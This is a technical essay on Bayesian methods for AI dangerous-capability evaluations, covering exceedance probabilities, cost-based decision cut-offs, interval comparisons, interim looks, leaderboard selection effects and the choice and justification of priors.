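For a single Beta posterior, the probability that a threshold T is exceeded is the area under the curve to the right of T. When an analyst fits a hierarchical model by simulation, it is the share of simulated draws above T, so 7,800 draws out of 10,000 give 0.78. Epidemiologists commonly use this probability. *Multi-Scale Multivariate Models for Small Area Health Survey Data* uses it on Chilean survey data to find areas with unusually high rates of diabetes or obesity, with estimated national rates as the thresholds.

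### How it differs from a p-value and a confidence bound

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 for the task that an AI model passed in eight of ten runs. The p-value is the chance of eight or more passes if the success probability is exactly 0.5, which is 56/1,024, or 0.055. The exceedance probability is the chance that the success probability is above 0.5, given the eight passes in ten runs. With a uniform prior and no information from other tasks, the posterior is Beta(9, 3) and the exceedance probability is 0.967.

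One minus the p-value is 0.945, close enough to the exceedance probability of 0.967 that the two could be confused. When the analysis includes the other five tasks, with a group mean μ of 0.25 and a concentration κ of 10, the exceedance probability falls to 0.59. The p-value stays at 0.055 because it uses only this task's runs.

The 95% lower confidence bound for eight passes in ten runs is 0.493, just short of the 0.5 threshold. As with a confidence interval, the 95% guarantee applies to repeated use of the procedure, so the bound does not give the probability that this AI model's success probability is above 0.493 or above 0.5.

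Frequentist methods can also address the opposite claim, that a capability is absent. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi test whether the success rate is below a safety threshold. They also offer a sequential version of the test that needs up to 40% fewer trials. They conclude that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. Their test assumes independent trials, so it would overstate the evidence from many runs on a few tasks.

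### Which quantity the threshold applies to

An evaluator can compute the probability of exceeding a threshold for any quantity that has a posterior distribution. *Covariate adjustment in Bayesian adaptive randomized controlled trials* notes that a trial's stopping rule may likewise use different functions of the posterior. In a capability evaluation, the threshold could apply to the AI model's average success over the tested tasks, its success probability on a new task of the same kind, or its highest success probability on any tested task.

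The six tasks with 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 passes in ten runs show how far apart the answers can be. With μ fixed at 0.25, the probabilities that each quantity is above 0.5 are:

| Quantity | κ = 2 | κ = 10 | κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the six tested tasks | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Success probability on a new task | 0.18 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |
| Highest success probability among the six | 0.94 | 0.60 | under 0.01 |

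The average is low for every κ because five of the six tasks have low pass rates. For a new task, the evaluator knows only the shared distribution. At κ = 2 this is Beta(0.5, 1.5), which has 18% of its probability above 0.5. The last row depends almost entirely on the eight-pass task.

Which row matters depends on the threat. If an attacker must succeed at whatever target comes up, the new task is the closest match. An attacker who can choose among targets benefits from the tasks the AI model does best, including untested ones. At κ = 2, the chance that at least one of six new tasks has a success probability above 0.5 is about 0.70.

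*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar distinction without a statistical model. A single success at a task shows that the AI model has that capability and sets a lower bound on its ability. A 60% score on a set of cybersecurity questions predicts performance on other questions from that set, but real-world tasks do not come from a standardised set, and the model may perform much better on them. An exceedance probability for a new task does not account for this difference, because it assumes the new task comes from the same distribution as the tested ones.

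Besides choosing between typical and average success, an analysis must specify which tasks the average covers. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a package from the UK AI Security Institute that determines when an evaluation has collected enough runs. For pass/fail results, it computes what Pilditch calls a population mean by averaging the success probabilities of the tested items in each posterior draw. The resulting interval therefore describes only the tested items and leaves out the uncertainty from choosing them. In the six-task example at κ = 2, that average has a posterior standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, while the mean over the wider range of tasks has a standard error of about 12 points.

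### A cut-off from costs

A developer also needs to know how high the exceedance probability must be before it acts. Suppose that adding safeguards when the AI model is below the threshold has a cost F, the cost of a false alarm. Failing to add them when it is above has a cost M, the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing extra. If q is the exceedance probability, the expected costs are:

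- adding safeguards: (1 − q) × F
- not adding them: q × M

Adding safeguards is cheaper when (1 − q)F < qM, which rearranges to

q > F / (F + M)

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the losses from the two errors. If the errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

Here is the rule applied to the eight-pass task, with a threshold of 0.5, F = 1 and M = 9:

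| κ | Exceedance probability | Expected cost of adding safeguards | Expected cost of not adding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 5.3 |
| 50 | under 0.01 | about 1 | under 0.1 |

The developer should act at κ = 2 and κ = 10 but not at κ = 50, so the same eight passes lead to opposite decisions depending on how similar the analyst assumes the tasks are. An analyst who is unsure of κ can average over its values. The exceedance probability is 0.78, well above the cut-off, when the three values are weighted by the 63%, 33% and 4% calculated from the six tasks' results.

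The decision can also depend on which quantity the threshold applies to. At κ = 2 and a cut-off of 0.1, safeguards are required if the threshold applies to the best task or to a new task (0.18), but not if it applies to the average. With a cut-off of 0.95, the usual standard in scientific work, none of the three would have triggered action.

Every cut-off implies a ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss, even if nobody has stated it. A cut-off of 0.95 makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, and few people would accept that ratio for an AI model that might help build a biological weapon. Critics can argue about a stated ratio more easily than about a probability alone.

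The two-cost rule is crude because it treats a miss as equally bad whether the success probability is 0.51 or 0.95. A fuller analysis assigns a cost to each action at every possible ability and picks the action with the lowest expected cost under the posterior. Ryan, Brock and colleagues (2020), in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*, an analysis of Bayesian clinical trials, describe this approach and report that trials have rarely used it, partly because it is computationally heavy. They also cite Spiegelhalter and Freedman's objection that any precise statement of such costs is speculative, and that implicitly recognising the costs of errors is more realistic. The objection is stronger for catastrophic misuse, where nobody has a record of past losses. A developer can still check whether its decision changes when the ratio is 3 or 30 instead of 9. For the eight-pass task at κ = 10,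 the decision stays the same at both ratios, which give cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.03.

### Comparing intervals

Luettgau and colleagues use a different rule in HiBayES. They compare the 95% posterior intervals of two AI models and draw one of three conclusions. If the intervals do not overlap, the AI models perform differently. If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the AI models perform equally well. Luettgau and colleagues present the ability to draw this last conclusion as a great advantage over significance tests, which cannot support a claim of no difference.

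This conclusion does not follow. Suppose AI model X passes 500 of 1,000 independent runs and AI model Y passes 6 of 10. With uniform priors, the 95% interval is 0.47 to 0.53 for X and about 0.31 to 0.83 for Y. X's interval is inside Y's, so the models count as equal under the rule. But the posterior probability is only about 22% that their success probabilities are within 5 percentage points of each other, and about 21% that Y's is more than 20 percentage points higher.

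The rule treats a lack of data as evidence of equality. The fewer runs an evaluator gives Y, the wider Y's interval becomes and the more likely it is to contain X's. A developer could therefore make a new AI model appear no more capable than a safe predecessor by barely testing it.

The test for a difference errs in the other direction, by missing real differences. Suppose two AI models pass 50 and 64 of 100 independent runs. Their intervals, about 0.40 to 0.60 and 0.54 to 0.73, overlap, so the comparison counts as inconclusive under the rule. Yet the probability that the second AI model is better is about 0.98. When two independent estimates have intervals of equal width, the gap needed to avoid overlap is about 1.4 times the gap needed for a 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), another Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, likewise recommends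 declaring a difference only when intervals do not overlap. Following this advice guards against false claims of superiority on a leaderboard, but in a safety evaluation it would hide real increases in capability.

An analyst can avoid both errors by using the posterior distribution of the difference between the two AI models' success probabilities. The share of posterior draws in which this difference favors the new model, or favors it by some stated amount, estimates the probability that the new model is better by at least that much. If one statistical model covers both AI models, the draws also reflect whatever the two estimates share, such as the difficulty of tasks that both attempted, which separate intervals leave out.

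A claim of equality also needs a margin, which is the largest difference the evaluator would treat as unimportant. The evaluator declares equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference lies within the margin. With a margin of 5 points, X and Y are far from meeting this standard. If two AI models each passed exactly half of their runs, each would need about 770 independent runs for a 95% interval to fit within that margin.

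Pilditch uses this method to check whether stopping early changes an evaluation's result. He ran nine evaluations in full and compared each score with the one optstop would have produced by stopping early, which would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. Averaged over the nine settings, the difference was 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to 0.003, well within his margin of ±0.02.

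Three of the nine settings were undecided when analyzed individually. The two of these that used pass/fail scores would have counted as equivalent under a margin of ±0.05. An evaluator who sets the margin after seeing the interval can therefore choose the conclusion.

Luettgau and colleagues also suggest using posterior intervals to judge whether performance differs from a threshold such as 25%. Basing a decision on these intervals introduces another hidden cut-off. A developer that acts only when the whole 95% interval lies above the threshold requires an exceedance probability of at least about 0.975, which treats a false alarm as 39 times as bad as a miss.

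### Looking at the results more than once

Evaluators often see results while the runs are still going, and could stop as soon as the exceedance probability passes the cut-off. Statisticians disagree about whether stopping early in this way requires a correction.

Bayesians argue that the posterior depends only on the prior and on how probable the observed results are under each ability. Suppose the eight-pass task's tenth run was its second failure. The posterior is the same whether the evaluator planned ten runs or planned to stop at the second failure, because both plans make the probability of the results proportional to p⁸(1 − p)². The p-value is 0.055 if the evaluator planned ten runs, but 0.020 if the plan was to stop at the second failure, since the chance of needing at least ten runs is 10/512. Pilditch calls the Bayesian position the Stopping Rule Principle. He says that it holds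 for optstop's hierarchical estimates of whole groups, but not strictly for its estimates of single items, because their prior changes with the data.

Ryan and colleagues explain why many Bayesians think false alarms are the wrong concern. Frequentists calculate the probability of the data, so each extra look adds another chance of an extreme result, whereas Bayesians calculate the probability that the treatment works, which extra looks should not distort. Ryan and colleagues suggest that researchers might even stop controlling the false positive rate. *Statistical significance and its critics* replies that the error probability would still be high, but the posterior would not reflect it.

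A small example shows what the critics mean. An evaluator tests one task with a threshold of 0.5, a uniform prior and the cut-off of 0.1. After 10 runs, three passes are enough to trigger action, because the exceedance probability is then 0.11. After 20 runs, it takes eight passes. Exact binomial calculations give these error rates:

| True success probability | Error | One look, after 20 runs | Looks after 10 and 20 runs | Two looks, with a cut-off of 0.4 at the first |
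|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | False alarm | 23% | 63% | 27% |
| 0.55 | Miss | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

The early look nearly triples the false alarms, because after ten runs the posterior is still so wide that uncertainty alone is often enough to trigger action at a cut-off as low as 0.1. It also catches more AI models that really are above the threshold. Raising the first cut-off to 0.4, which requires five passes in the first ten runs, returns the error rates to roughly their original levels.

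Both sides are right about the quantities they calculate. If true success probabilities were distributed as the prior assumes, an exceedance probability of 0.9 would be correct nine times in ten, however often evaluators looked at the data. The critics calculate how often the rule would err at one fixed true value, and that error rate does change with the number of looks. The Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior being accurate, and in a small suite the prior on κ can determine the result.

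The disagreement also arises partly because the cut-off of 0.1 was derived for a choice between adding safeguards and not adding them. After ten runs, the evaluator can also collect ten more before deciding, an option the simple formula leaves out. If more runs are cheap and waiting is safe, a full decision analysis would often favor waiting. A higher cut-off at the early look roughly allows for this.

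### Simulated operating characteristics

The operating characteristics of a decision rule are how often it errs in repeated use. With one task and two looks, an analyst can calculate them exactly. For a hierarchical model with several looks, the analyst usually has to simulate:

1. Choose true success probabilities for the tasks, for example a set in which every task is below the threshold.
2. Generate artificial results from them, with the planned number of tasks and runs.
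3. Fit the planned statistical model and apply the decision rule at each planned look.
4. Repeat thousands of times and count the false alarms or misses.
5. Repeat for other true values, and adjust the cut-offs if the errors are too frequent.

The simulation affects only the rule that turns the posterior into an action, not the statistical model or the posterior computed from the real results. Regulators require this kind of simulation evidence for Bayesian drug trials, particularly late-stage ones. The tutorial *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* calls simulation fundamental for understanding adaptive designs and says that the cut-off often depends on the interim looks, the prior information and the required error rates.

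Ryan and colleagues worked through an example based on BALTI-2, a trial that compared salbutamol with a placebo in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome and aimed to recruit 1,334. In their version, the trial declared success if the final posterior probability that salbutamol lowered mortality was above 0.98. It could also stop early at any interim look if success was nearly certain or very unlikely. They simulated 10,000 trials for each of several designs, with up to 50 interim looks. They set the true death rate at 44% in both groups to measure false positives, then lowered it to 35% with salbutamol to measure how often the trial would detect a real benefit.

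In simulated trials that could stop early only for success, the false positive rate rose above the 2.5% target as the number of looks at the data increased. Allowing trials to stop early only for lack of promise generally lowered the false positive rate, but it also lowered the chance of detecting a real benefit.

Ryan and colleagues also report that moving three looks to later in the trial cut the false-positive rate from 2.54% to 2.43%. With 10,000 simulated trials, each rate has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, so this difference could easily be chance. Telling such similar designs apart would take many more simulated trials.

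In a capability evaluation, a miss is more dangerous than a false alarm. Declaring a drug effective corresponds to declaring the AI model above the threshold. Stopping a trial for lack of promise corresponds to ending an evaluation early because the AI model looks safe, which can produce misses. An evaluator who adopted a drug regulator's priorities would control false alarms tightly and pay little attention to misses.

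Ryan and colleagues' simulation compares two groups of patients and has no hierarchy. Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004), in *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, tested exceedance rules in hierarchical models. They simulated disease counts in the 532 wards of Yorkshire, setting the risk at the background level in most of them. The statistical models pulled each ward's estimate towards those of its neighbours, and the rule flagged a ward if its relative risk had more than a 0.8 probability of being above 1.

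With the most widely used statistical model, the rule wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of wards with background risk. It almost always detected wards with triple the background risk, even with about five expected cases per ward. It needed about 50 expected cases to detect an isolated ward with 1.5 times the background risk even half the time.

Shrinkage typically pulled the posterior mean for the wards with triple risk down to about half the true risk, yet the exceedance rule still flagged them. Likewise, an evaluator who reported only the shrunken estimates from a hierarchical analysis of a task suite would make an exceptional task look less alarming than its exceedance probability would.

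The second is that a cut-off suited to one statistical model can fail with another. A model that sorted wards into risk classes required a different rule, which flagged a ward if there was more than a 5% chance that its risk was above 1.5. When the simulated map contained many high-risk clusters, that rule produced too many false positives, and Richardson and colleagues had to raise the 5% to 40%. Disease mapping differs from evaluating AI on task suites, but an old cut-off could also fail if an evaluator changed the statistical model.

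The closest evidence from AI evaluation concerns intervals rather than decision rules. Ryan and colleagues point out that if posterior probabilities are well calibrated, stopping when a credible interval is narrow enough avoids the repeated-looks problem, because it involves no yes-or-no verdict. Pilditch's optstop uses this approach, and by default it stops testing a group of items when the group's 97% interval is narrower than 5 percentage points. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it, so that testing continues long enough to catch rare successes.

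The weak point of this approach is calibration. In Pilditch's simulations of pass/fail data with moderate differences between items, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. They never contained it when every item had a true success rate of exactly 0% or 100%. Pilditch attributes the 80% to small samples and says that his method guarantees the width of the interval, not its coverage. But an evaluator who takes an exceedance probability from the same posterior still needs it to be calibrated. If the errors are roughly normal and centred on zero, 80% coverage means that their true spread is about 1.5 times what the posterior implies. A stated exceedance probability of 0.10 should then be about 0.19, and a developer who acts only above 0.15 would wrongly decide not to act.

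### When only the top scores are public

Outsiders judging whether AI has passed a threshold rarely see all the runs. They see leaderboards, which show the best systems, often after developers have chosen which versions to submit. If a developer tries ten equally able versions and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) audits published rankings for this problem by checking whether a published lead could appear without a real one under a stated assumption about selection. It does not claim that any provider tested versions in secret.

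*Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting* (Long, ICML 2026) treats the problem as a decision with unequal losses. Its data are snapshots of the k best scores at successive dates, and its statistical model includes the selection that produced them. Repeated snapshots can constrain estimates of how the best performance rose over time. A final leaderboard cannot always do so, because different paths can lead to the same final scores.

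A companion paper, *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations* (Long, 2026), gives a constructed example with 1,000 systems in which the same final leaderboard is compatible with two histories. Performance comes within 0.05 of its ceiling after 23.03 units of time in one history and 75.13 in the other. A policy that depends on when AI models will reach a given level could require different actions under the two histories.

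The evidence for the method is limited. On simulated data, the model that used repeated snapshots made the correct yes-or-no decision in 219 of 225 cases, but a model that used only the final snapshot did equally well. The repeated snapshots helped reconstruct the path of progress, though the intervals for when progress levels off often missed the true value.

The companion paper also tested a selection-aware statistical model on public archives, including LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The model failed to recover known values from simulated data, predict the archives or give calibrated uncertainty, and its stronger claims did not pass Long's preset checks. An outsider could use the approach to show that a published leaderboard does not determine the timing of progress, but not yet to calculate a reliable exceedance probability from that leaderboard.

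## Choosing the prior before the results are seen

An exceedance probability depends on the prior as well as the results. In the six-task example, the same eight passes require safeguards at κ = 10 but not at κ = 50. Evaluators who choose the prior after seeing the passes can use it to steer the decision. The analysis plan should therefore specify the full prior, including its numerical values and the reasons for them, before the first scored run.

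### Ability, spread and slope

Three priors matter most in a hierarchical model of a capability evaluation. The first is on the group mean m, which is average ability on the logit scale. The second is on τ, the spread between tasks, which controls the strength of shrinkage. The third is on the slope β, the rate at which success falls as tasks get harder, and is needed only if the statistical model includes a measure of difficulty such as human time.

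In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues give overall ability a Normal(0, 1) prior on the logit scale, which places 95% of the prior on success probabilities between 0.12 and 0.88 and only 0.16% on those below 0.05. This is reasonable for a general benchmark, but for a suite of dangerous tasks that earlier AI models almost never passed, it would assume a much higher success probability than their results suggest. Data from six tasks would not fully override the prior. With a between-task spread of 1.5 logits, the standard error of the mean is about 0.6 logits (1.5/√6), so the prior gets about 27% of the weight and raises an estimated success probability from 0.25 to 0.31.

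A very wide prior on the logit is not neutral, because it favors success probabilities near 0 or 1. A Normal(0, 10) prior puts 77% of its mass on success probabilities below 0.05 or above 0.95. A uniform prior on the success probability has a standard deviation of only 1.8 on the logit scale.

### Few tasks and the prior on spread

Every task gives some information about average ability, so the results correct a poor prior on the average fairly quickly. The spread across tasks is harder to learn, because an evaluator has to compare many tasks to see how much they differ.

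The six tasks with 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 passes show the effect of the prior. In this example, two analysts both fix the group mean at 0.25 and allow the concentration κ to be 2, 10 or 50. The first gives the three values equal prior weight. The second expects the tasks to be alike and gives the values weights of 5%, 15% and 80%. The table shows each analyst's exceedance probability for the eight-pass task at a threshold of 0.5. The last column is for a hypothetical thirty tasks, with each of the six results occurring five times.

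| Prior on κ | Six tasks | Thirty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Tasks expected to be alike | 0.52 | 0.90 |

With thirty tasks the two analysts nearly agree. With six, their difference of opinion moves the answer by 26 points.

Neutral priors for the spread are hard to construct. For years a common choice was the inverse-gamma distribution on the variance τ², partly because it simplifies the computation. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, used an example to show serious problems with the supposedly uninformative versions. When both parameters are set to 0.001, for instance, the density for τ falls roughly as 1/τ once τ is above about 0.03, so the prior gives the range from 0.03 to 0.3 logits about as much probability as the range from 0.3 to 3. This does no harm when there are many tasks that clearly differ, because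 the results rule out the tiny values of τ. With few tasks, the results often can't rule them out, and the posterior then depends on the 0.001, which the analyst chose only because it looked harmless.

Gelman recommends putting the prior on the standard deviation τ instead. He suggests a uniform prior in general and a half-t distribution (the positive half of a bell curve with heavy tails) when there are few groups. With few groups, a uniform prior leaves very large spreads plausible, which in a capability evaluation would inflate the probability of high ability on an untested task. His preference had changed again by 2018, when *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on his blog, favoured a half-normal distribution with a scale of 1, written HalfNormal(1). The post also mentions priors that keep the estimate above zero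 when an analyst reports only the single most probable spread. Without such a prior, that estimate can be exactly zero, which amounts to complete pooling.

Statisticians have not settled on one prior for the spread. Kass and Natarajan (2006) wrote in *A Default Conjugate Prior for Variance Components in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* that the problem has no standard solution. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors produced less bias in the estimated spread in most settings, while inverse-gamma priors produced shorter intervals with similar coverage.

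None of this work used AI evaluation data, where spreads appear to be larger than the usual default priors imply. The intraclass correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA correspond to a between-task spread of at least about 1.6 logits. HalfNormal(1) gives only 11% probability to a spread that large or larger. For agent tasks, even this usual weak default tends to shrink estimates too much, which can hide an exceptional task.

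### Simulating results from the prior alone

An evaluator can find out what a prior implies before any AI model runs a task. The method is the prior predictive check:

1. Draw a value for each unknown (mean, spread, slope) from its prior.
2. Draw success probabilities for the tasks from the resulting group distribution.
3. Simulate passes and fails with the planned number of runs.
4. Repeat thousands of times and look at the simulated results.
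5. Ask whether they cover what could plausibly happen. If they do not, change the prior and record both versions.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend this check and aim for mildly informative priors that data can easily overturn. Their first use case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding and reasoning scores, is a good case for trying the check. They put a HalfNormal(0.1) prior on σ, the spread between the two domains on the logit scale. The estimates of 0.47 and 0.84 have logits of −0.12 and 1.66, which are about 1.8 apart.

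The calculation that follows is not theirs, but it uses only their published equations. Given σ, the gap between two domains is normal with mean zero and standard deviation √2 × σ. Averaging over the prior on σ gives the distribution of gaps to expect before seeing any answers. The table compares it with the distributions from two wider priors:

| Prior on the spread | Median gap (logits) | 95% of gaps are below | Chance of a gap of 1.8 or more |
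|---|---|---|---|
| HalfNormal(0.1) | 0.05 | 0.31 | about 1 in 1.3 million |
| HalfNormal(0.5) | 0.26 | 1.5 | 3% |
| HalfNormal(1) | 0.52 | 3.1 | 15% |

Near a success probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.31 logits is about 8 percentage points, so HalfNormal(0.1) is a strong prior. The results contradict it, with an observed gap of 37 points. A check before the analysis would have revealed the problem, because it was already plausible that an AI model's coding and reasoning scores would differ by more than 8 points.

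The prior does little damage to the published estimates, because each domain has more than a thousand answers. It has a much larger effect on the estimated spread between domains, because only two domains were tested. The most probable value of the spread is about 0.35 under the tight prior, HalfNormal(0.1), and 0.92 under the wide prior, HalfNormal(1). A 95% prediction interval for a third domain would run from about 0.47 to 0.83 under the tight prior, which is no wider than the gap between the two tested domains. Under the wide prior, it would run from about 0.07 to 0.97.

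On a small suite, the tight prior would also distort the individual estimates. For the six tasks with a mean of 0.25, HalfNormal(0.1) would lower the estimate for the eight-pass task from 0.80 to about 0.26 and reduce its exceedance probability at a threshold of 0.5 to almost zero.

The same scale appears in the other two use cases. When Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, they gave HalfNormal(0.1) priors to the spread between AI models, between domains and between benchmarks. Yet Claude's success probability was about 0.37 on DS-1000 and about 0.86 on MBPP, the other coding benchmark, a gap of more than 2 logits. The MBPP figure is inferred from the DS-1000 result and the 0.47 for coding overall. For the GAIA runs, they widened the prior to HalfNormal(0.5) for the spread between tasks and between AI models, but kept 0.1 for the spread between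 difficulty levels.

Their prior on the Beta layer worked better. They gave its concentration φ a Gamma(1, 0.1) distribution, which has a mean of 10. For a task with an average success probability of 0.5, the all-or-nothing pattern requires φ below 2, which has a prior probability of 18%. The prior makes the pattern unlikely but doesn't exclude it, so 11,650 runs could easily reveal it.

### A slope prior that nobody chose

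METR's time-horizon analysis contained a prior on the slope for some time before anyone treated it as one. The intended method was maximum likelihood, with no prior beyond an implicit flat one. According to METR's research note, the code instead maximised this expression until a correction on 3 March 2026:

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

Dividing by C leaves the answer unchanged and turns the penalty into −β²/C. The logarithm of a normal density with mean zero and standard deviation s is −β²/(2s²) plus a constant, so the penalty has the same effect as a Normal(0, s) prior on the slope, with s = √(C/2). Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it deliberately. C = 10 alone does not determine the strength of this prior, which also depends on how the analysis scales the task weights.

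A slope of zero means that human time has no bearing on whether an AI model succeeds, so pulling every slope towards zero made each fitted curve shallower than the data warranted. This moved horizons in opposite directions for strong and weak AI models, because a curve tends to pivot around the task lengths where the results are most informative. Suppose a strong AI model passes 75% of two-hour tasks, and the fit keeps that point fixed. Lowering the slope from 0.7 to 0.6 raises its 50% horizon from 9.6 hours to 12.5. For a weak AI model that passes 25% of half-hour tasks, the same change cuts the horizon from 6.2 minutes to 4.8.

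Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. The 80% horizons had generally been too low, with larger errors for earlier AI models. The penalty is still in the code for convenience, but it has no practical effect at C = 100,000. A 20% error is well inside METR's confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. The error would still matter to a developer with a threshold at a fixed number of hours, because it was largest for the AI models nearest to any such threshold.

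Regularisation can be helpful if it pulls towards a sensible value. Barry reasoned that zero was a poor target but the average slope might be a good one, and a single slope shared by all AI models did predict held-out task families best. This suggests a slope prior of the form

β_i ~ Normal(β̄, s)

with β̄ estimated from all the AI models tested so far and s small. The choice has large consequences. Barry's figures imply a slope of about 0.6 when the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is fitted alone, and about 0.8 when all AI models share one. The shared slope puts its 50% horizon at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. Moving the centre of the prior from zero to 0.8 would thus have changed the published figure by more than correcting the error did.

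The evidence for a very small s comes mostly from tasks far shorter than 12 hours, so an analyst could reasonably keep s a little above zero. An analysis plan that listed "slope: normal, centred on zero" would at least have prompted a reader to question that choice.

### Where a prior can come from

The most detailed official guidance on justifying a prior comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010, and in January 2026 it published a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The draft is not binding and concerns treatments and patients, but the types of prior it describes apply fairly directly to capability evaluations.

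**Weak default priors** express general uncertainty and add as little information as possible. The FDA draft notes that results usually overwhelm such priors. Citing Gelman's 2006 paper, it adds that a weak prior can have a large effect on a parameter about which the data provide little information. Between-task spread in a small suite is such a parameter. The dated entry for a default prior needs the distribution, its scale (labeled as a standard deviation or a variance, since software packages differ) and the range of results from its prior predictive check.

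The prior can come from evaluations of earlier AI models. Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing the posterior from each evaluation, either within a company or publicly, and using it as the prior for the next. Spreads and slopes are safer to reuse than abilities, which can jump between versions and so need discounting. The spread in task difficulty probably changes more slowly.

The FDA draft asks sponsors to set the rules for including old studies before searching for them, to describe every source they used or excluded, and to include contrary evidence. It notes that fixing the borrowing method before seeing the old results can help. Evaluators can rarely do that, because the same team usually ran the earlier tests. They can still list every earlier AI model and suite version, with dates, and give a reason for each omission. Otherwise a developer could build a reassuring prior from only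 its weakest releases.

In structured expert elicitation, analysts question experts according to a fixed procedure and turn the answers into a distribution. The questions work best when they are about results the experts can picture, rather than parameters. Suppose an expert on hacking tasks guesses that the AI model's success rate on a typical task is 20%, and is 90% sure that it is between 5% and 50%. On the logit scale, these answers fit a Normal(−1.4, 0.9) prior for the mean. The expert also expects the AI model to have at least a 60% chance of passing one task in six. In a normal distribution, about one task in six lies more than one standard deviation above the centre, and 60% is 1.8 logits above 20%, so the implied between-task standard deviation is 1.8. A half-normal prior with a scale of 2.7 has a median of 1.8.

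The FDA draft mentions formal elicitation as a way to use expert consensus in setting the amount of borrowing. It advises sponsors to consult the agency first and specify the procedure in advance. For a capability evaluation, the dated record would contain the questions, each expert's answers before any discussion, the experts' relevant interests, and the rule for combining answers that disagree.

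**Sceptical or alarmed priors.** A sceptical prior in medicine gives little probability to very large benefits. The FDA draft suggests using one when many similar drugs have failed, but says this has not been standard practice. In trials with interim analyses, a sceptical prior can replace a stricter early cut-off, because it raises the evidence needed to declare success early. An enthusiastic prior can keep a trial from stopping too soon for lack of promise.

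A capability evaluation has a similar asymmetry, but here the more dangerous error is to conclude wrongly that an AI model is weak. The table shows three priors for a single task with a threshold of 0.25. The sceptical prior, Beta(1, 9), has a mean of 0.1, and the alarmed prior, Beta(5, 5), has a mean of 0.5. Both carry as much weight as ten runs.

| Prior | P(above 0.25) before any run | After 0 passes in 10 | After 3 passes in 10 | Straight failures needed to fall below 0.1 |
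|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 9) | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.26 | none |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 8 |
| Alarmed, Beta(5, 5) | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 21 |

With a cut-off of 0.1, the AI model would be cleared under the sceptical prior before any runs, but under the alarmed prior it would not be cleared even after failing ten runs in a row. If it passed three of ten runs, safeguards would be needed under all three priors.

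Evaluators who adopt an alarmed prior should say so, and should not also lower the cut-off for the same reason. The cut-off already accounts for a miss being worse than a false alarm, so only evidence that high ability is likely justifies an alarmed prior. If the same worry affects both, it counts twice, and nobody can tell afterwards how much more weight the decision gave to a miss than to a false alarm. Evaluators can be more transparent by basing the decision on a prior that reflects the evidence and reporting the alarmed one beside it.

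### What the FDA asks of a prior

Under the FDA draft, sponsors specify and justify the full prior in the trial protocol. The justification covers how strongly the prior influences the result and how often the design would lead to a wrong conclusion with that prior. Informative priors need more support than weak ones, but in either case the protocol gives the exact distribution, the assumptions behind it and the data that informed it. If the analysis uses a function of the parameters, the protocol also describes the prior implied for that function. This description would show, for example, that a Normal(0, 10) prior on the logit favors extreme success rates.

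When sponsors borrow outside information, the draft asks for more:

- a measure of influence, such as the effective sample size, which is the number of patients that the prior is worth
- simulations of prior-data conflict, in which the results are notably inconsistent with the prior
- planned sensitivity analyses with a range of other reasonable priors.

In a capability evaluation, effective sample size is easily expressed as a number of runs. At κ = 10, the group distribution counts as much as ten runs in each task's estimate, and each task in the six-task example has ten runs of its own. Readers can use this comparison to judge the shrinkage without understanding κ.

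The draft also distinguishes the analysis prior, which produces the reported posterior, from design priors, which generate the true values in simulations. If evaluators use the same prior for both, the simulations assume the prior is right and cannot show what happens when it is wrong. To test HalfNormal(0.1) as an analysis prior, for example, they would simulate tasks with spreads of 1 or 2 logits and count how often the decision rule misses a capable AI model.

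The importance of the prior depends on how the evaluators set the cut-off. The draft lets sponsors choose a cut-off by simulation to keep the false positive rate at a set level, typically 2.5%, and considers this suitable for priors that carry no outside information. Sponsors can instead interpret the posterior probability directly, or weigh the consequences of false positives and false negatives, as in the cut-off for safeguards. If they interpret the probability directly, the draft requires a prior that accurately summarises the existing evidence. A developer who acts at an exceedance probability of 0.1 is also interpreting the probability directly, and so needs such a prior too.

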